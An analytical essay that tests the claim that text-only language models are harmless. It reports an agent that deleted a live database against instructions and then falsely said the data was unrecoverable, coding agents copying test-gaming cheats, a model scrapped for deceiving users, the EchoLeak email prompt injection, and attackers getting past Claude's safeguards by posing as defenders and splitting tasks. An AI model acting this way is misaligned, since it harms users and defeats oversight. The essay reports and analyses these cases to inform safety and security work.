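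The trial's own records suggest another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the core tasks. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method, both of which they could do on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

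But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a success rate at the bench of about 41%. The 29 may have been unusually careful, and the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, roughly half of those who tried had already chosen the wrong materials or an unworkable method before they touched any equipment.

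Rodriguez and colleagues also reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The trial's result may already be out of date if it failed to find uplift mainly because the advice was wrong, but better models will help less if the main reason was that the participants were clumsy. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to settle this, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

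Smith had hoped that chatbots' mistakes would defeat any terrorist who relied on them, and the trial partly supports him. Novices often can't spot a wrong answer that an expert would notice, so bad advice wastes their time. But this protection depends on models being unreliable, and developers are working hard to make them more reliable for other users.

Most trials have tested novices, who have the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts are more likely to gain speed and troubleshooting help. Both groups already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. AI could therefore add more to what a competent biologist can do than to what a beginner can, even if the beginner's test scores rose more in a trial.

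### Safeguards introduced before the results

Developers added safeguards without waiting for the laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of precautions than it had used for any earlier model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's planning trials contributed to that decision. The precautions included filters that block answers about biological and similar weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it classed its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological and similar weapons.

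"Could not rule out" is a low standard of evidence, and the laboratory trial later made the danger from novices look smaller than the planning exercises had. But Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would always be getting results about a model it had already replaced. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them, and notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

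It is less clear how well the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of them had used Claude Opus 4, so the finding mainly applies to models with weaker protection. Filters also have to distinguish students from attackers, even when both ask exactly the same question.

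### Results that nobody had

The biology trials concern information that people could in principle have found themselves. Smith's argument also assumed that anything new a chatbot said would be wrong, but chatbots have since produced many new, correct results in mathematics.

One of OpenAI's unreleased models disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI published the disproof in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. A literature search in April would have found the conjecture but not the disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented results on ten more long-standing problems.

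OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes hundreds of manuscripts covering 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

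Nobody could have found these proofs in a library, because nobody had written them. This refutes premise 4 as a claim about everything a model can write, but it doesn't show that the new knowledge is dangerous. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. He expected some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

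### The attack on HAWK

New mathematics can do harm more directly in cryptography, where it can expose other people's secrets. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology competition to find schemes that would resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years, over two rounds, without finding a serious flaw.

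Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was feasible. Claude found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended, which removed much of the scheme's appeal.

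Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. Within a week, the designers had withdrawn HAWK from the competition. No harm resulted, because nobody was using the scheme yet. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, considered the episode encouraging, since the competition exists to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. That is fair, but it depends on who found the flaw. The researcher who worked with Claude was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. A criminal group with the same model and $100,000 would have had no reason to tell the designers.

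Claude had tools when it found the attack, so it was not working as a text-only system. Several copies worked together in a sealed computing environment, where they could exchange messages, read published papers, and run calculations in Python and Sage, a program for mathematics. In one exchange, one copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible and another worked out how to use it. It is less clear what tools the model behind the October manuscripts had. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), and agents usually have tools.

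Willison reported in July 2025 that an OpenAI model had written proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, without using any tools. The problems were new to the model, but the people who set them already knew the answers, so the proofs are evidence of original reasoning but not of new knowledge.

How the model reached its result matters little for premise 4. The HAWK attack ended up as a paper and some demonstration code, all of which Claude could have delivered as text. If a company lets a model run calculations in a sealed environment and shows the user only the finished text, the user gets the same thing as from a text-only system clever enough not to need the calculations. Tools do matter to whether a strictly text-only system could have found the attack. They probably helped a great deal, since Claude used them to test its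 ideas.

New results are also hard to check. In the same project, Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Two researchers, who weren't specialists, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The Hacker News (2026) called this checking the visible bottleneck. An attacker might have less trouble, because if he can run an attack and see whether it produces the key, as Claude's attack on HAWK did, he doesn't need to understand why it works.

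### Materials, equipment and skill

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, do the work and avoid attention. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a stocked laboratory and didn't ask them to carry out the whole process, yet only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks.

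Forecasters have tried to estimate how much these other barriers matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecast is only informed guesswork, but it fits the defender's reply, because the risk rises much less than the novices' success. A doubling would still be a very large effect for a product sold for writing emails and code.

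Some of these barriers may also weaken. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments from a written request and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such laboratories reduce the practical skill their users need. People still built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

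The reply about barriers is a good one for biology, but it replaces premise 4, that the chatbot makes no difference, with the claim that other things will stop the attacker even if the chatbot helps. The strength of that claim depends on how carefully suppliers check their customers and how closely laboratories control access, which nobody can learn by examining the chatbot.

The reply hardly works for cryptography. Someone who has a practical attack on a signature scheme needs only a computer and perhaps some rented processing time, and the attack comes with the code to run it. In HAWK's case, the public was protected because the flaw was discovered before anyone had adopted the scheme.

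Premise 4 holds best for the requests most people usually make, such as how to remove a stain or what a medical term means, where a search would usually have done nearly as well. It held up fairly well in a laboratory trial of beginners using models from mid-2025, though the trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. It does not hold for virology questions that experts with a search engine usually got wrong, or for a new proof written by a model.

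## Text that machines carry out

The attack on HAWK came with code, which works without persuading anybody. Premise 2, that text does nothing until a person acts on it, is false when software carries out the text without a person, as the database did with `DROP TABLE orders;`. The software may also be a calendar, a browser, a robot's controller or another model.

### Adding a meeting to a calendar

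When an agent uses a tool, the model and the harness take turns adding text to the same conversation. Anthropic's *Tutorial* for programmers shows this with a small calendar agent. A user asks for a half-hour meeting with Alice and Bob at ten on Monday, 30 March 2026.

1. The harness sends the model this request and a description of a tool named `create_calendar_event`. The tool needs a title, a start time and an end time, and it also accepts a list of guests.
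2. The model replies in an agreed format. Its reply names the tool and fills in the details, with "Sync" as the title, 10:00 and 10:30 as the times, and two email addresses. The reply comes with a signal that the model is waiting for a result.
3. The harness recognises the format, extracts the details and passes them to an ordinary function.
4. The function returns an event number and the status "created". The harness adds these to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
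5. The model continues the text by telling the user that the meeting is in the calendar.

At step 5 the model may request another tool instead, and the harness then repeats steps 3 and 4. Repeating these steps also lets an agent respond to failures. For example, when a user tries to invite 15 people, the function returns an error saying the limit is ten, and the model offers to split the meeting into two sessions.

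The tutorial's agent never schedules anything, because its function returns "created" without connecting to a calendar. The model can't detect this, so it writes the same sentence it would have written if a real calendar had returned "created". To schedule real meetings, a programmer has to change the function but not the model.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop. Tool descriptions reach OpenAI's models as text in their hidden instructions, and the results usually come back as text too. An agent that issues refunds therefore has the same kind of program at its core as GPT-2.

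Which premise an agent breaks depends on what "the system" means. If it means the model, premise 1 is true because the model outputs only text, but premise 2 is false because a harness acts on that text without waiting for a person. If it means the whole product, premise 1 is false. Defenders can fairly choose the second reading and say that their argument was never about agents. But then nobody can tell whether the argument covers a model by examining the model alone, because the answer depends on the code around it.

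A programmer can set the harness to require a person's approval before step 3. Otherwise, the loop can run with no one watching. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the developer's program receives a reply.

### A leak through the display

Programmers build the calendar loop on purpose, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a model's text have an effect that nobody at Microsoft intended. The assistant answers employees' questions using their own email and documents. The company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it before the details came out in June.

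According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began with an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee who received it did not have to open it. If they later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as taking leave, Copilot would find the email and follow the instructions. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and take it as an instruction.

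The instructions made Copilot include in its answer a web address containing private information. In earlier attacks of this kind, the information escaped when the victim clicked on a link (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). In EchoLeak, the software that displayed the answer contacted the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Display software often does this for innocent reasons, such as loading a picture.

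The employee had asked a question but hadn't acted on the answer, and he might not even have finished reading it. The attack also didn't need a tool for sending messages, because the display software accidentally worked as one. A company could therefore have wrongly believed that its assistant only showed text to staff.

The EchoLeak entry in a public database of software flaws, GCVE (2025), puts the flaw in a general category for output that a "downstream component" uses without it first being made safe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5. These scores describe what an attacker could have done. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft found no evidence of an attack and said that no customers were affected.

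A screen that showed only plain characters would have blocked this route. But most people want an assistant to have features such as clickable links and pictures, and each requires software that interprets the text.

### Code that people run

A person who copies code from a chatbot and runs it has acted on the text, so premise 2 is true in her case. She is protected only if premise 3 is also true and she can see what is wrong with the code.

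Models now write much of the code that people run. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a company securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026. Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so its share is probably higher than most companies'.

Generated code can work in ordinary use and still be unsafe. Suppose a shop asks for a page where customers search for their orders by name. The simplest code inserts the customer's text directly into a database command. It passes every test that uses ordinary names, but a customer who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read other people's orders or delete the table. Programmers call this SQL injection and have known how to prevent it for decades.

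In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave 89 programming tasks to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the product that EchoLeak affected. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote had a security flaw. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found flaws in 45% of the results. Newer models' code worked more often but was hardly any safer. Both tests used tasks where flaws were likely, so the rates for ordinary code should be lower, and the models of late 2026 may do better.

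Neither test compared the models with people, who also write insecure code. Two experiments did, with conflicting results. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues at New York University had 58 students write a shopping-list program in the language C. The students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Both experiments used assistants from before ChatGPT, and the participants wrote or edited much of the code themselves.

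People who rely on generated code may also become worse at checking it. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* quotes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Minutes later, those who had used AI scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz about what they had done.

Invented package names create a different risk. Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A line in a program or an installation command tells the computer to fetch them. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Joseph Spracklen of the University of Texas at San Antonio and his colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, as were 21.7% of those named by open models. In total, the models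 invented more than 205,000 different names.

Normally the computer reports that it can't find the package the model invented, and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, and the computer will then fetch whatever that person has put there. An attacker needs to guess which names models will invent, which is easier because models often repeat them. When Spracklen's team ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

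Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested this by publishing an empty package under a name that chatbots had invented. People and programs downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Some may have got the name from other people rather than from a chatbot, since at least one large company had copied it into its instructions. Looking up the package before installing it could have protected a programmer only until Lanyado published it, because after that she would have found it.

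### A deleted database and a break-in

An agent can run commands before anyone has a chance to look them up. The earlier example of the deleted orders table was invented, but something very similar happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

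The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He recovered it, but he could have lost it permanently if he had believed the text on his screen. The agent could delete the data only because Replit had given it access to the live database while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development and live databases apart. This stops an agent from reaching live data during development, even if the model itself doesn't improve.

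Some users, unlike Lemkin, want an agent to do damage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had stepped in at only four to six important points in each campaign. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several in a second, so no person could have read each one before it ran.

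The group hid its purpose from Claude by claiming to do defensive security tests and by splitting the work into steps that looked harmless. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account. But Anthropic had little to gain by exaggerating how useful its product was to spies, except perhaps a reputation for having powerful models.

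A text-only chatbot could have supplied many of the same commands, but the attackers would have had to copy each one, run it and paste back the result, thousands of times. This would have been a real obstacle to an attack that depends on trying many things at many organisations.

### Driving a robot

Noah Smith wrote in 2023 that a language model could not give instructions to a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot modelled on the Unitree G1. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts.

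The models could keep only the notes and code they had written during practice, so they could carry what they learned about handling the robot into later attempts only as text.

A success rate of 61% is too low for most jobs. If a household chore consisted of three such tasks and the failures were independent, the robot would finish it about 23% of the time. A simulated robot also can't break dishes or hurt anybody, so developers can tolerate failures that they could not accept in a real kitchen.

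How well a model controls a robot also depends on what its text has to specify. In tests in July 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They did much better when they supervised a controller, a separate program already trained to move the robot. The model might output a command to walk to a table, and the controller would calculate how to move each leg. At the time, Anthropic concluded that the leading models could not control humanoid robots without such a controller.

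Smith was therefore right that a robot's motors don't understand sentences, but wrong that engineers would have to design a robot in a silly way before it could take orders from a language model. A controller that accepts short commands is a sensible design. It also helps with delay, which *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, identifies as a limitation. Language models take time to think and to send commands over the internet. A robot that has started to fall can't wait several seconds for a command, but the controller can keep it upright in the meantime. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that agents may soon be able to use any robot or internet-connected device much as they already use software.

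### Models that read other models

An agent's text often goes to another agent, which may treat it as an instruction. Willison argues that prompt injection works because models can't reliably distinguish the sources of their tokens. The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email reach the model as one continuous text. He compares this to SQL injection, which programmers can prevent completely by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in emails and web pages, but this only makes prompt injection less likely to work.

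A model can also influence another model without giving it instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments on AI coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, as if the test for an adding program expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could write a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the mistake. A cheating agent might violate its instructions by writing a program that returned 5 whenever it was given 2 and 2.

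Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, the record also labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, based on whether it passed the tests. The table combines results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
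| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 20% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, and the same warning | 82% |

Agents seem to have treated the labels as permission to cheat. In one comparison, Vaid told agents working alone only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and hadn't been told this. Seeing how to cheat also mattered. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed agents how to pass it, and many copied even cheats that the record had labelled as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

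Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads in a network depends heavily on the task.

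These results don't show how often cheating starts in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The total of 20,111 agents also counts the same agent once per round in some experiments. Still, the comparisons are strong evidence that text from one agent can change what another does, even when the text contains no request. They also show that testing agents one at a time can miss this effect. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have expected about one agent in 14 to cheat, but could then have put the model in a team where nearly all the agents cheated.

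A model can also be a better filter than premise 3 requires a person to be. On all 84 occasions when Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. But choosing a particular company's model doesn't guarantee this behavior. Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Smith's revision

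In 2026 Smith explained in Noahpinion why he had become more worried about AI since 2023. He said he had missed that "code is just a language". A model can learn it as it learns English, and in some ways more easily, because a computer can check whether the code works. He now thinks he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs" in his original post.

This is a good correction, and like the calendar example, it places the difference between chatbots and agents in the software around the model. But the ability to write code doesn't separate the two by itself. ChatGPT could already write programs when Smith published his first post, and people were already running them. It lacked a harness to run the code, return the error message and let the model try again. Smith partly recognises this when he says he failed to foresee models writing code in an automated, "end-to-end"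 way.

Two of Smith's new fears depend on machines that carry out AI-written text. One is that AI will write the software for tractors, harvesters and food factories, and that people will forget how to repair it. If the software then failed, or an AI sabotaged it, food supplies could collapse within weeks. He doesn't rank this fear first, because he expects people could call in a rival company's AI to fix the problem.

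Smith is more afraid of a terrorist who uses AI to design dangerous viruses and take over automated laboratories that could make them. Smith, an economist, says he still needs to ask biologists how realistic this is. When he asked GPT-5.2, the answer was that automation would not remove the biological constraints and that new viruses still needed testing in a laboratory. His scenario also assumes that many laboratories will run with nobody able to stop them, which is not yet true.

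Smith still considers an army of robots a distant threat, since robotics is fairly rudimentary and AI will for years need people to act for it in the physical world. But he no longer expects those people to stay in control of the work. He thinks "brute economic forces" will remove them wherever a machine can work without them.

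## Why text-only systems are given tools

Smith's 2023 argument depended on premise 6, the forecast that a text-only system will stay text-only. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already given two reasons why people would turn such systems into agents. Agents are worth more because they complete tasks themselves, and the ability to act also makes an AI better at finding answers. Branwen was replying to proposals like Karnofsky's, in which the AI works out the best action and a person carries it out.

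### Finishing the job

Branwen's economic argument is that customers will pay more for a machine that acts when advice is a poor substitute for what they want. A driver wants to reach her destination, and good directions still leave her to do the driving. An investor can't use advice about a share that is valid for only a few microseconds, because no person can trade that fast.

Waiting for a person also limits what anyone gains from a faster machine. Here Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope. If human checking takes a share *h* of the total time, and a machine does everything else *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

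S = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, S approaches 1/*h*. Suppose a lawyer spends half an hour drafting a contract and half an hour checking it, so *h* is 0.5. An AI that drafts ten times as fast cuts the hour to 33 minutes, a speed-up of 1.8. Even an AI that drafts instantly cuts it only to 30 minutes, a speed-up of 2.

The temptation to drop human checks grows as the AI improves. Suppose an insurance clerk takes 54 minutes to prepare a claim and a supervisor takes 6 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would raise output by 11%, which few managers would think worth the risk. If an AI prepares the claim in 54 seconds, checking takes up 87% of the time, and dropping it would make the process nearly eight times as fast. The check catches as many mistakes as before, but it now reduces output far more.

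The formula assumes that the AI stops while each claim is checked. In practice, the supervisor can check one claim while the AI prepares the next, and the insurer can hire more supervisors or check only the largest claims. Speed also brings risks. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen argued that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so it was hard for anyone to step in before the losses mounted. He accepted that regulation and the fear of such disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to continue.

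The person in the loop may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Branwen writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, even slips of the mouse. Chess suits this argument unusually well because everything relevant is on the board, whereas a supervisor may know something about a claim that nobody has entered into the computer.

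### Acting to find better answers

Branwen also argues that an AI learns and reasons better if it can choose what to look up, which examples to study and how long to think. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares only how well the two perform, not how much damage each could do.

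*ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, tested a small version of the idea by having a language model alternate between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches. On a fact-checking test, the model scored 60.9% when it could search and 56.3% when it could only reason. On questions that required several facts, searching lowered its score slightly, from 29.4% to 27.4%. The model did best on both tests when it could switch between searching and reasoning from what it already knew.

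Many of the actions Branwen describes happen entirely inside a computer, such as a network choosing which part of an image to examine or AlphaGo playing against itself. A developer can allow all of these and still show the user only text, as when Claude tested its ideas about HAWK in a sealed environment. Branwen's argument is therefore a strong reason to give a model a calculator or a search engine, but a weak reason to give it access to anyone's email account. A strong reason for email access has to come from the economic argument.

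### A tool that recommends its own promotion

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the oracle proposals with Bostrom, considered an AI tool that only suggests plans. A user asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources she controls, which include the AI itself. Because the AI may be her most capable resource, the best plan for almost any goal could be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A less blunt plan might require people to consult the tool at every step and do as it recommends.

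A text-only system can be given tools without deceiving anyone. If a hospital asks it for the cheapest way to heat the wards, the right answer may be to let the system control the boilers.

One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop as instructed. He was sure this could happen in a simple invented case but left open how far it applied to real systems. The hospital also has to accept the plan, and its managers can refuse.

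Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each step seemed like a good idea. This was closer to what happened, and people took those steps without needing an AI to suggest them.

### Tools from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | New power | What its makers said about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Other programs could send it text and use the reply. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line | OpenAI would cut off harmful uses such as spam and harassment |
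| December 2021 | WebGPT | Searching the web and following links | Very low for this model, but potentially much more serious for better ones |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Mixing reasoning with actions, including shopping on a simulated website | A model might find private information or do harm, so the tests allowed no real purchases |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Running code and using services such as Expedia and Instacart | Plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, or help people commit fraud |
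| June 2023 | OpenAI's function calling | Using any tool that a developer described to the model | A tool's output might contain hostile instructions, so programs should ask users before sending email or buying anything |
| October 2024 | Claude's computer use | Seeing a screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing | Web pages might hijack it, but it was better to start while models were less capable |
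| February and May 2025 | Claude Code and Codex | Editing files and running commands on a programmer's behalf | Claude Code asked for approval, and Codex worked without internet access |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Dots | Acting unprompted across a user's email, accounts and shopping | Users decide which accounts to connect |

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a useful early case because it documents the safety assumptions its developers relied on. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser, and people preferred its answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time. The model could search and follow links but could not fill in forms. The team pointed out that if it had been able to, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and its training would probably have rewarded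 this. They thought that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence of safety developers should need before giving it access to the web.

The restriction on forms lasted less than three years. In 2023, ChatGPT's own browsing plugin could still only fetch pages, although other plugins could pass on orders and bookings. From October 2024, Claude could type into any form on the screen. In May 2025, OpenAI launched Codex, its programming agent, without internet access. Eighteen days later, it let users turn on internet access, with a warning that attackers might use the connection to steal code or passwords.

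The makers usually described the danger accurately and chose a restriction that contained it. A later product, sometimes from another company, then removed the restriction because it also prevented something useful. New precautions often replaced it, such as training models to ignore hostile instructions. Anthropic argued for releasing computer use early so that people would discover the problems while models were still weak. That argument was reasonable, but a company can make it for every release, since each model is weaker than the next.

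Programmers adopted agents quickly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Dots and Muse

Personal agents brought the same powers to people who don't write code. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for customers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A dot can browse the web, send email and buy things on its own initiative, if the user has connected the accounts it needs. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords, and that a separate feature, Wallet, completes purchases once the user approves them. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will find ways to help "before you ask",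 whereas in 2023 Smith had found it reassuring that a language model runs only when somebody asks it for text.

Meta's agent Muse, a rival to OpenAI's Dots, is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted Muse heavily in the week before Dots came out and presented it as a new peer to Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

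Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This bears on premise 5, that the system has no stake in what the reader does. Even if the model has no aims, Meta earns money when a user buys something through Muse, but not when Muse talks her out of buying it.

The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives assured customers that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as people intend. Scrapping a finished model is the kind of caution the WebGPT team had asked for. But Dots were expensive to run, and in November OpenAI began sending some of their tasks to cheaper models. Those models may be just as well behaved, but the assurance was about GPT-6 Astra, and it was out of date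 within about two months.

### The person who approves

Most agents still need the user's permission for some actions, so premise 3 might hold for them even though they aren't text-only. The user reads the proposed action, judges it and can refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users check requests carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. For better evidence, Anthropic ran a controlled test in which a research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

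The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these approval requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. If the figures are roughly right, the automated check protects users better than their own approval did, but nobody reads most of the commands before they run.

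The motive was partly the one Branwen had predicted. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that if every command needs approval, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In team and business accounts, people who used the automated check produced about 25% more code changes than those who did not, although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One programmer complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so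 programmers who pay little attention on average may still be more careful with the requests that matter.

Careful reading doesn't always help, because many requests show a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

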